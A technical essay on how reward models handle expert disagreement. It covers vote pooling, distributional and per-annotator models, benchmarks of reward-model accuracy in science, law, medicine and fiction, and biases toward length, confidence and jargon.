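Different standards cause a further problem when developers pool everyone's comparisons. Suppose 60% of experts rank three critiques A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A 60% majority prefers A to both B and C. Yet a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the individual comparisons will rank B first.

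The reason is that training adjusts each critique's score until its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If each expert compares every pair, the average number of wins per expert is:

- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

B has the most wins because every expert prefers it to C, while 40% put A last. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of experts prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B.

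The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks candidates by their total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training produces the same ranking whenever the judgements depend on what they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as which expert made the judgement. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and scores that can take any value, so a real network will only approximate the result.

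B is arguably a reasonable winner. Nobody ranks it last, and a journal that wants a critique all its readers will respect might well prefer it. But B wins only because C is in the data. If the experts had compared only A and B, A would have won 60 to 40. A developer who adds weak answers to make a dataset more varied could therefore change which strong answer scores highest.

The rule also gives experts a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, leaving A first with 1.2. Paid annotators probably have no reason to do this, but partners at a firm might if their judgements will train the firm's own reward model.

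Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, as Lv and colleagues did. This puts A first, but it leaves out of the training data the fact that 40% of the experts ranked A last of the three. Two standard ways of preparing the same judgements give different winners, and papers often mention the choice only briefly.

Neither method accounts for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. Training on numerical ratings can avoid this by averaging how much each answer is worth to each person, but it gives more influence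 to anyone with extreme views. On a legal memo, though, the expert with the extreme view may be the only one who has noticed that the argument would expose the client to sanctions.

### Scores that keep the disagreement

A reward model can instead give each answer a distribution of scores. The simplest version predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, and calculates the chance that a randomly chosen expert prefers A:

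P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ turns its input into a probability, like the sigmoid. A wide spread pulls that probability toward 50%, so the model can represent an answer as good on average even when experts are divided about it.

Zhang and colleagues compared such models with ordinary ones on accuracy and on how well they recognised disputed pairs. They measured recognition as the chance that a model ranks a disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

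| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref disputes | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at recognising disputes. A narrow gap between two scores did not indicate that experts would disagree. Models that predicted a mean and spread recognised disputes better without losing accuracy, but 0.6 is still a weak signal. A firm that used it to decide which memos need a second lawyer would miss many that do.

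Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread in scores to improve safety. They trained reward models on a mixture of judgements, some about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of the jailbreaks. For a model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, the rate was 32.1% when they used the average of the distribution, but 13.4% when they used the bottom end. Using the bottom end gave 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring legal memos this way would favour memos that no group of lawyers thinks terrible over some that most lawyers think excellent.

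A mean and a spread can't show that experts are split into two groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human scores often fall into separate clusters, and describes a reward model whose predictions can have several peaks. Its predictions have several peaks more often for answers that people disagree about.

#### Training on the share of votes

Another option is to predict what share of experts would prefer each answer. If a share p prefers A to B, the loss is:

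loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is the average of the ordinary loss over the individual votes, so it does not remedy pooling. A single Bradley–Terry model trained this way will still rank B first in the example above, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three vote shares.

Several reward models together can represent disagreement among experts. Suppose 60% of experts prefer critique A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all prefer B to C. Five models match these shares exactly if three rank the critiques A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained groups of eight reward models to match vote shares in this way, using four datasets, and compared them with an ideal single model that always backs the majority. That ideal model has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, because it acts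 as if everyone agreed. The groups of eight matched the vote shares more closely. This is a rather easy comparison, though, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities and can therefore represent a split vote.

Most datasets have too few votes per pair to estimate the vote share reliably, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model for ten votes on each training pair. They then trained the reward model to put a bigger gap between the two scores when the votes were closer to unanimous. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of the vote share rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It barely changed on questions with one right answer. The test had only 150 pairs, and the human estimates came from three people guessing how ten others would vote. A language model's ten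 votes may also be a poor predictor of how ten philosophers would vote.

#### One output per expert, and juries

A reward model can also predict each expert's judgement separately. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a network that takes as input the item and a list of learned numbers representing the person who judged it. The loss sums the errors over every combination of person and item, so the network learns what the experts have in common and how each differs. When an expert has made few judgements, the differences learned for that expert may be mostly noise. *PEBS* (2026) therefore uses partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimates toward the group's, most strongly for those with the least data.

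Predicting each annotator's judgment lets a developer choose the panel. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person using a classifier allocate seats on a jury to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills the seats with annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's verdict and combines the results. A hospital could give half the seats to nurses even if doctors had supplied 90% of the data. This makes the weighting an explicit choice, whereas in pooled data it depends on who annotated the most.

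There is some evidence that keeping disagreement in the training data improves the trained model as well as the score. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained language models directly on them, without a separate reward model. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority vote did. But it also left about three times as many ratings to train on, which may explain part of the benefit. The raters were members of the public, so the result may not hold for specialists.

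*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports less encouraging results. Giving its classifier a separate output for each annotator made its predictions appropriately uncertain on disputed posts, but neither this design nor training on vote shares made it more accurate on them. This is unsurprising, because accuracy on those posts means agreeing with a majority that a different set of annotators might have reversed. A better measure of these methods is how well they predict the split among annotators.

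### Nine experts and their business proposals

Individual experts' judgements are hard to predict. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried to copy the judgement of nine specialists, three in language technology research and six in the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

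Some experts' scores were much harder to predict than others'. Without any information about the expert, the model predicted the exact score 34% of the time for one expert and 2% of the time for another. The four methods tested included training on an expert's past scores, but even with the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%.

The researchers used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights, to teach the model about each expert's professional background. More surprisingly, adding the criteria that the expert claimed to use lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and raised it for one. Adding the expert's reasoning about example proposals also lowered accuracy for seven, compared with using the background alone.

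Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning that experts can't fully put it into words. If so, that would be bad news for rubrics, which rely on experts to write down what they value. But there are several other explanations:

- The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and may have been unable to apply the criteria. A stronger model might have benefited from them.
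- The experts answered the questionnaire after they had scored the proposals, so their stated criteria may be rationalisations, or may reflect a later change of mind.
- Most of the falls were small. One expert's drop of 2.3 percentage points appears to be a single judgement out of 43, and another's drop of 0.8 points a single judgement out of 124. Only one expert's accuracy fell by more than 5 points.

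The accuracy measure was also strict, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. A model that ranked every proposal correctly but always scored one point too high would get zero. Something similar may have happened with innovativeness, where average accuracy was 4%. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would do better, which suggests that the model was using the wrong part of the scale. A more lenient measure would still have given poor results, because 42% of predictions made with model editing were off by two points or more.

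The study is therefore good evidence that one model can match some experts' scores much more closely than others', and that a list of criteria is not enough for a small model to reproduce an expert's scores. It is weaker evidence that the experts' standards can't be stated at all. One test would be to give a human colleague the same criteria and see whether they help her predict the scores.

### Whose judgement should count

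One view is that a reward model for professional work should follow a single professional standard. Clients hire a law firm partly because its memos meet the same standard whichever associate writes them. Some dissent is also wrong. If a lawyer prefers a memo with an invented citation, the score shouldn't reflect that preference. And a policy usually has to give the user one answer, so somebody must decide which answer is best.

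This view is most convincing where a field has written its standards down. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) gave language models specialist knowledge before they evaluated texts. The knowledge seemed to anchor their judgements in fields with shared conventions, such as rules for citation, but not in more subjective ones. Similarly, the experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed more about law than about the arts. The language models, however, may have converged on what textbooks recommend, which practitioners don't always follow.

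The opposing view is that there is often no single standard, so the one a reward model applies is invented. Lin and colleagues argue for representing several expert perspectives and keeping their disagreements visible. *PEBS* points out that a reward model trained on pooled judgements fits an average rater who may not correspond to any real person. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate model of each reader's preferences in fiction, then sorted the models into two groups without using any information about who the readers were. Most general readers fell into one group and most literary critics and experts into the other, so a score halfway between the groups might suit neither.

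The choice of judges may matter less for comparing AI systems than for judging single answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared how a benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged the same chatbot answers. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked six models in the same order. The paper cautions against relying much on this result, because it estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change the order of ten models 86% of the time.

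How a score should treat disagreement depends on what the experts disagree about. If lawyers comparing two memos disagree about whether one states the right deadline, they can look it up, and the score should follow whoever is right. But they may still disagree about whether to lead with the boldest objection, even after clarifying the task and rereading both memos. A single number would then hide a disagreement that the client would want to know about, so it would be better to report, for example, that 60% of the panel preferred one memo, and why the others did not. Someone still has to choose the panel and, if the score will be used to train a policy, decide how much the minority counts, since reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer.

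## How closely the scores match experts in science, law, medicine and writing

Studies of reward models in expert fields usually report accuracy against "human preferences". The people judging range from scientists assessing ideas about their own research to Reddit users voting on short stories, and in law many of the labels come from language models. An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing who the judges were, what they compared and how often such judges agree with each other.

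### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

The largest study is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked scientists with recent preprints to rate research ideas generated by language models. A model first extracted background and a puzzle from each paper, leaving out the author's hypothesis. In one example, the background explains that some lenders to poor borrowers hold a whole group responsible if one member defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual loans. The author's hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure one another.

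Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test the idea) and probability of being true. They also said how willing they would be to adopt each one. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

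Bao and colleagues turned each scientist's ratings into preference pairs and trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to give separate scores for the three qualities. They used a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin. They kept only pairs of neighbours in a scientist's ranking, because training on every possible pair produced a model that was right on about 90% of the training pairs but fewer than 60% of new ones. The test used 5,000 pairs that the model had not seen:

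| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, asked which idea is better | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The general reward model performed close to chance, and two others did no better. Bao and colleagues report an average improvement of 14 percentage points over the strongest baselines, but that average excludes o4-mini (second row of the table), a prompted model that searches the web before it answers. The improvement over o4-mini is 3 to 8 points.

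The main comparison instead used prompted models that rated each idea separately. They did very badly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the more novel idea only 30% of the time. It often gave both ideas the same rating, which apparently counted as an error because the scientists' pairs contained no ties. The low score therefore doesn't mean that it usually rated the less novel idea higher. Asking the same model to compare the ideas directly raised its accuracy to 53%, but the answers changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question.

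#### Whether the model learned to recognise the author's own idea

The trained model's prompt included the scientist's own hypothesis as a guide to that scientist's perspective. The hypothesis was relevant because scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible, more probable and less novel. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. An increase of 0.2 in similarity was associated with a probability rating about 0.7 points higher and a novelty rating about 0.6 points lower.

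A reward model could therefore do well by rating the idea closer to the author's hypothesis as more probable and the more distant one as more novel, without assessing probability or novelty. If the general reward models were not also given the author's hypothesis, they did worse partly because they had less information.

Some of this preference may be justified, because the authors had already done the research and may have had evidence that ideas close to their hypothesis were true. But a funder using the score to choose between rival research programmes would want to know how much of the score came from an idea's resemblance to one side's view. A simple test would be to rank the ideas by similarity to the authors' hypothesis and compare that ranking's accuracy with the reward model's. The published baselines include an idea's distance from the puzzle, but not its distance from the authors'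 hypothesis.

Training on quality ratings did avoid another bias, related to seniority. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI-generated ideas, but seniority made no significant difference to how scientists rated the ideas' quality.

#### The 61% benchmark

Bao and colleagues compare these results with agreement between peer reviewers. Using 26,731 conference submissions, they took pairs of papers that one set of reviewers had scored differently and checked whether another set ranked them the same way. It did so 61% of the time. The reward models in the table exceed this, but the comparison is not like for like:

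- The reviewers gave overall scores to whole papers, mostly in computer science. The scientists rated specific qualities of hypotheses a few sentences long.
- Each test pair comes from one scientist who rated both ideas. Two conference papers usually have different reviewers, so a difference in strictness can reverse their order and lower the agreement rate.
- The reward model's test pairs were neighbours in a scientist's ranking, which probably made them harder than average. The peer-review pairs had no such restriction.

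Because of the second difference, 61% underestimates how often two scientists would agree about the same ideas, and Bao and colleagues accept that it is a lower bound. Most preprints have several authors, so a co-author could rate the same five hypotheses, which would give a better benchmark.

#### One model for all the sciences, or one for each

Bao's team also trained a model on all four fields together and compared it with models trained on one field. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy of the all-fields model, and the second is that of the field's own model:

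| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63% / 69% | 57% / 62% | 64% / 67% |
| Social science | 63% / 64% | 62% / 62% | 64% / 67% |
| Medicine | 62% / 67% | 66% / 60% | 68% / 66% |
| Chemistry | 63% / 60% | 59% / 48% | 68% / 62% |

Specialising helped in biology, made little difference in social science, gave mixed results in medicine and made results worse in chemistry. The researchers attribute this to the amount of data in each field. That fits biology, which supplied 68% of the papers, and chemistry, which supplied 3%. It fits medicine and social science less well, because specialising worked less consistently in medicine even though medicine supplied 20% of the papers and social science only 9%. Unless social scientists were much more likely to respond, something else must explain that difference.

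Social scientists gave AI-generated ideas the lowest ratings of any field. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because social science has many competing interpretations and little consensus for AI to imitate. It is slightly surprising, then, that the reward models predicted social scientists' ratings about as well as those of scientists in other fields. Evidently, a lack of consensus about a field's theories doesn't always make its members' judgements harder to predict, at least when the model has information about each member's views.

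#### Long research reports

For longer scientific writing, most available comparisons test prompted graders rather than models trained on preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that grades AI-written reports on computer science questions. Five experts ranked the reports in groups of three, taking 45 to 50 minutes per group. Pairs of experts agreed 55.0% of the time, and the grader agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. Experts could declare ties, so random guessing would probably score below 50%.

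Hwang and colleagues also collected figures from similar benchmarks. Four benchmarks, including their own, had percentages for both agreement between experts, which ranged from 55% to 84%, and agreement between graders and experts, which ranged from 50% to 75%. In three of the four, graders agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other. In Hwang and colleagues' own study, the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' rankings of individual reports was only 0.25, or 0.36 where the experts agreed. They conclude that these comparisons are better suited to ranking whole systems than to checking single reports.

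### Two legal benchmarks with almost the same name

Two research teams released legal benchmarks called LegalRewardBench within about a month of each other in 2026. The benchmarks test different things, and neither simply records which answers lawyers preferred.

#### Chinese legal tasks

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 pairs of answers, mainly on Chinese law. The tasks range from reciting statutes and predicting sentences to drafting indictments and defence pleadings. Annotators with legal expertise used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. A program scored the answers that could be checked by rules, and a language model scored the rest using the rubric. A human checker then reviewed each pair, and the team kept only the pairs where the checker agreed with the automatic label.

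The labels are therefore machine judgements that a person confirmed. Keeping only confirmed labels should remove many mistakes, but it also removes the pairs on which a person and a machine disagree, which are the most useful for testing whether a reward model's scores match human judgement.

Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to compare the answers, had the highest accuracy at 86.9%. The best models trained on general preferences scored about 78%. In a check on a 5% sample, two people agreed on 79.2% of pairs when ties counted and 83.9% when they did not. This is a fairer human comparison than the one in the science study because it concerns the same task. However, the test favored Claude by excluding pairs on which the checker and the automatic label disagreed. The human checkers also had an advantage because they worked from the rubrics and Claude did not.

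Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general-purpose models are the most reliable judges and that models trained on general preferences transfer poorly to law. The first claim fits their results. The second mostly reflects size, because the leading prompted models are much larger than the trained ones. Comparing models built on the same base gives a different picture:

| Base model | Prompted | After training on general preferences |
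|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |

General preference training helped in all four cases, though usually by only 2 to 4 points. A firm that can afford a leading model should probably prompt it, but a firm that needs a small model would do better with a trained one.

Training on legal data gave mixed results. The team made 39,000 legal preference pairs and used them to train Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.0% as a scalar reward model but rose to 79.0% as a generative one. Both kinds of training improved the weaker Qwen2.5-7B by 5 to 7 points. But GPT-5.2 labelled the pairs by comparing answers with a reference, and about 33,000 of the pairs came from exam questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of what training on practising lawyers' preferences would achieve.

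Showing an untrained Qwen3-8B the reference answer raised its accuracy to 82.3%, more than any of the training did. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reference answer raised accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8%. These gains show that many of the questions have a correct answer and so aren't subjective in the sense used here. On the drafting tasks, however, reference answers helped some models but made GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5 worse. Claude's accuracy on drafting was 82.7%, but with only 124 pairs, the true figure could easily be 6 or 7 points higher or lower.

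Judges that were more accurate on the benchmark also tended to pick better answers. The researchers had a small model write four answers to each question on two other legal tests, then had each of ten judges pick one. The judges' ranking on the benchmark almost exactly matched their ranking by the quality of the answers they picked, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The gains were modest, though. The best judge raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst lowered it slightly.

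#### Answers that stay within the evidence

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower benchmark, which measures whether a reward model favours answers that the supplied documents support, and refusals when the documents don't contain the answer. For example, if a user asks what sentence a defendant received and none of the passages mentions it, the preferred response is to say that the evidence is insufficient rather than guess five years.

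Experts wrote the 100 underlying questions, which concern criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question with different sets of passages, and another, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers. A fixed rule turned those labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with labels from other language models, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer. This is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but they acknowledge that it doesn't replace validation by lawyers.

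The team trained language models to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones, then used the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) as the score. Ministral-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, started at 59.3% accuracy. Training on the legal pairs raised this only to 61.9%, while training on general pairs about sticking to evidence raised it to 67.6%. After the researchers rewrote answers so that preferred and rejected ones were similar in length, training on the legal pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, or 84.9% with the general pairs added.

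Those last two figures may be somewhat inflated. The evaluation data seem to include refusals rewritten in the same way as the training data, so the model may partly have learned to recognise their style. Results on American law are a better guide to how far the skill transfers. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, a clear improvement for a model that had answered "yes" to nearly everything before training. On bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

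#### Benchmarks with lawyers' own preferences

Guha's *LegalBench2* describes a benchmark that comes closer to measuring legal judgement. Several expert attorneys rank responses to tasks from litigation, transactions, legal aid and other areas by comparing them in pairs. The benchmark treats disagreement among attorneys as legitimate, and one proposed use is to rank AI systems separately for each attorney. The abstract gives no results. Until there are some, the 1,530 comparisons by lawyers in Yang and colleagues' JudgmentBench could be used to test reward models, though quality and length varied together in that study.

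### Medical researchers are not the same as physicians judging advice

The science study's medical figures come from researchers with papers on medRxiv, a preprint server for health research. The largest groups worked on infectious diseases, epidemiology and public health, and genetics. Respondents rated hypotheses about their own research, and the all-fields model matched their ratings on 62% of pairs for novelty, 66% for feasibility and 68% for probability.

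These results are weak evidence of how well a reward model would judge clinical answers. A researcher who rates a hypothesis as feasible means that someone could test it, which may be worth doing even if the hypothesis is probably false. A physician reading advice to a patient has to consider whether it is safe, misses an urgent symptom or would confuse the patient. The physician would also usually reject advice to try a treatment that probably won't work.

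HealthBench, the test of health advice mentioned earlier, is closer to clinical work, but its grader is a language model prompted to mark answers against physician-written criteria, not a reward model trained on physicians' preferences. The natural way to check the grader is to compare its mark on each criterion with a physician's. Agreement on these marks doesn't show that a physician would prefer the same answer because, as with the legal memos, a rubric's weights can rank the worse answer higher even if every mark is correct. High agreement would therefore support using the grader to find specific omissions, but would be weaker support for using its total to choose between two good answers.

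### Short stories and Reddit votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge fiction using stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts. They used upvotes as labels. No expert judged the stories for the dataset, and users could vote on one story in a pair without reading the other.

Votes depend on more than quality, so the team tried to remove some other influences. They excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They also required the story with more upvotes to have appeared later, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. The winning story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 more recent test pairs.

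One prompt asked for a story of up to 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer parts velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause, bows, and then starts shampooing her hair. In the losing story, Satan finally defeats God and smears his blood on the walls of an asylum. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising or funny turn, while many losing ones were dry or confusing.

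The best trained models matched the votes on 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge. The gap was much larger between models of the same size, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 58% when prompted and a scalar reward model built on a Llama model of that size scoring 78%. The prompted judges all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the lead over the best of them may not hold against current models.

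A generative reward model also scored 78% when it gave only a verdict, but 72% when it wrote out its reasons first. Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning can be harmful in subjective fields. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to reason from examples written by GPT-4.1 and picked up GPT-4.1's preferences in fiction from them. GPT-4.1 was right on only 70% of the pairs when prompted.

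No figure exists for how often two readers would agree on these pairs, so it is unclear whether 78% is close to the limit. Vote totals and majority verdicts should both be easier to predict than one reader's preference.

#### What happened with new stories

The researchers also tested whether readers agreed with the reward model about new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Forty-six crowd workers then compared these, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the reward model had picked as best 56.4% of the time.

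This result is only about 6 points better than chance, though the paper presents it as validation. The two stories were at opposite ends of the model's ranking, so they should have been easier to tell apart than most. Some of the shortfall may be because the stories were all competent and similar, or because paid readers have different tastes from Reddit users. Either way, the 78% does not hold for stories by language models, which a reward model would have to score if it were used to train a policy.

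The model performed similarly on five other writing benchmarks, which contain mostly machine-generated text, often with edits. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67% and was 52% across all 4,736 pairs. General reward models had done about as badly on WritingPreferenceBench, so training on one audience's taste in fiction seems to help little in predicting another's.

### When training in the field helps

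Across these studies, models trained on judgements from a field are usually more accurate than general reward models or untrained models of similar size. Training improved accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 points for biologists' ratings of ideas, by 20 for Reddit votes and by 25 for Victorian law with length-balanced data. The trained judge of philosophical critiques fits this pattern. The main exception is Chinese law, where legal training helped one small model and had mixed effects on another.

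Models trained in the field don't always beat a leading general model. They won by a few points on research ideas and stories, but the judges in those comparisons were from 2025. On Chinese law, where the comparison included newer models, prompting the best one worked clearly better than using any of the small trained models. The subject also matters, because a general model can state what a statute says without training on lawyers' preferences, but it can't easily predict which of two unproven ideas a particular biologist will find more novel.

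The gains were largest when the training and test labels came from the same kind of judge and covered the same kind of text. They shrank for bar exam questions and almost disappeared for stories written by language models. This suggests that much of what these models learn is how one group labels one kind of material. That may be enough for some users, such as a journal that trains a model on its own editors' decisions about submissions, but the model would need a new test before another journal could rely on it.

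The hardest quality to predict seems to vary by field. In biology, feasibility was the hardest of the three for both the all-fields model and the specialised one, and it stayed at about 62% even after specialised training. In medicine, the all-fields model found novelty hardest. On the Chinese legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst at judging information extraction from documents (81.4%) and drafting (82.7%), and best on legal knowledge (91.8%).

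Any reward model will look more accurate if its test leaves out close calls. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in score, and Fein and colleagues removed stories with similar vote totals, while Bao's team tested ideas that were next to each other in a scientist's ranking. The difference between biology's 62% and law's 83% therefore doesn't show that scientific feasibility is harder to judge than legal drafting. To compare fields fairly, researchers would need to report accuracy separately for narrow and wide gaps in quality and have a second expert judge the same pairs.

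## What reward models reward by mistake

A reward model's pairwise accuracy doesn't show that it recognises quality. Before the LitBench team balanced their dataset, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, so a model that only counted words would have been right 65% of the time. Some of the models trained on scientists' ratings were no more than 65% accurate.

### How training teaches a shortcut

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model can tell only which answer is longer, and scores the longer one g points higher. Its average loss is:

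loss = −0.65 log σ(g) − 0.35 log σ(−g)

When g, the longer answer's score advantage, is 0, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin flip. Each pair the longer answer won pushes g up with a strength of 0.5, and each pair it lost pushes g down equally hard. The longer answer won 65% of the pairs, so the average push is upward, at 0.15 (0.65 × 0.5 − 0.35 × 0.5). Training raises g to 0.62, where the model gives the longer answer a 65% chance of winning and the loss is 0.65.

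The calculation is the same whatever made the longer answers win, whether the experts wanted thoroughness or the better writers in the dataset wrote more.

A real reward model also uses content, so length helps only where the content is weak evidence of which response is better. Suppose experts always prefer the memo with the better analysis, which is the longer memo in 65% of pairs. If the model can identify the better analysis from content 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to length, then when the content favours the shorter memo, the odds that it is better are 3 × (35/65), or about 1.6 to 1. The shorter memo is therefore still the better guess. But if the model identifies the better analysis only 60% of the time, the odds fall to 1.5 × (35/65), or about 0.8 to 1, and the longer memo becomes the better guess. Training therefore favours relying on length most where quality is hardest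 to recognise, which is a particular problem for subjective questions.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) is the standard early reference on length. Later papers cite it for finding that length correlates with people's choices in preference data and that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of helpfulness. Longer answers often contain more content, so a correlation can't show whether the model is rewarding padding. A better test keeps the content fixed and changes only the length.

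In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor length by having GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. They compared the two rewrites so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would affect both. On average, four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while the majority of three human judges preferred it only 33.7% of the time. Only 89 pairs had a clear human majority, but the gap is too large to be chance alone.

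GPT-4o was instructed to change only the length, so the extra words were probably mostly padding. People may like long answers when the extra length adds content. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which analyses 49,383 votes between pairs of chatbots, the wordier chatbot won slightly less often, but answers that were long because they were complete did well. Prolific makes money by recruiting human raters, so it has an interest in showing that they judge well.

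Newer reward models can make the opposite mistake and penalize long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score correct and wrong answers to school mathematics questions. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words, which should not affect which answer scores higher. An older model, DeBERTa, was close to chance on the original answers but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models became more likely to score the wrong answer higher. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

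A length bias can also be strong but have little effect on accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of short scenarios about utilitarianism. All of them favoured the longer scenario, and the fitted effect implies that ten extra tokens would multiply a scenario's odds of being preferred by between two and four. Yet adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, because the better and worse scenarios were almost equally long on average. The same bias could reduce accuracy much more on legal memos, which vary more in length.

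### Confidence, jargon and layout

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models for a bias toward confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and changing nothing else. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, which is the worse error because the hedge would give readers a useful warning.

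People have a milder version of this bias. In Prolific's data, the chatbot whose confidence better matched its knowledge won slightly less often. Improving calibration by one standard deviation multiplied a chatbot's odds of winning by 0.91, which would lower an even chance to about 48%.

Reward models favor jargon more often than people do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers in technical language, people preferred the technical version 20.9% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. In a sample of the models' training data, however, the preferred answers tended to contain more jargon. Perhaps those answers also showed more expertise, and the models learned to reward the vocabulary along with it.

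The reward models also scored vague answers higher about 61% of the time. One question was how language researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The human judges preferred an answer that explained a few developments in some depth, but the models gave a higher score to one that mentioned data, methods, evaluation and future directions without explaining any of them. This example doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness, because the vague answer was a bulleted list and the specific one was in prose. A policy memo that mentions every consideration without analysing any could benefit in the same way.

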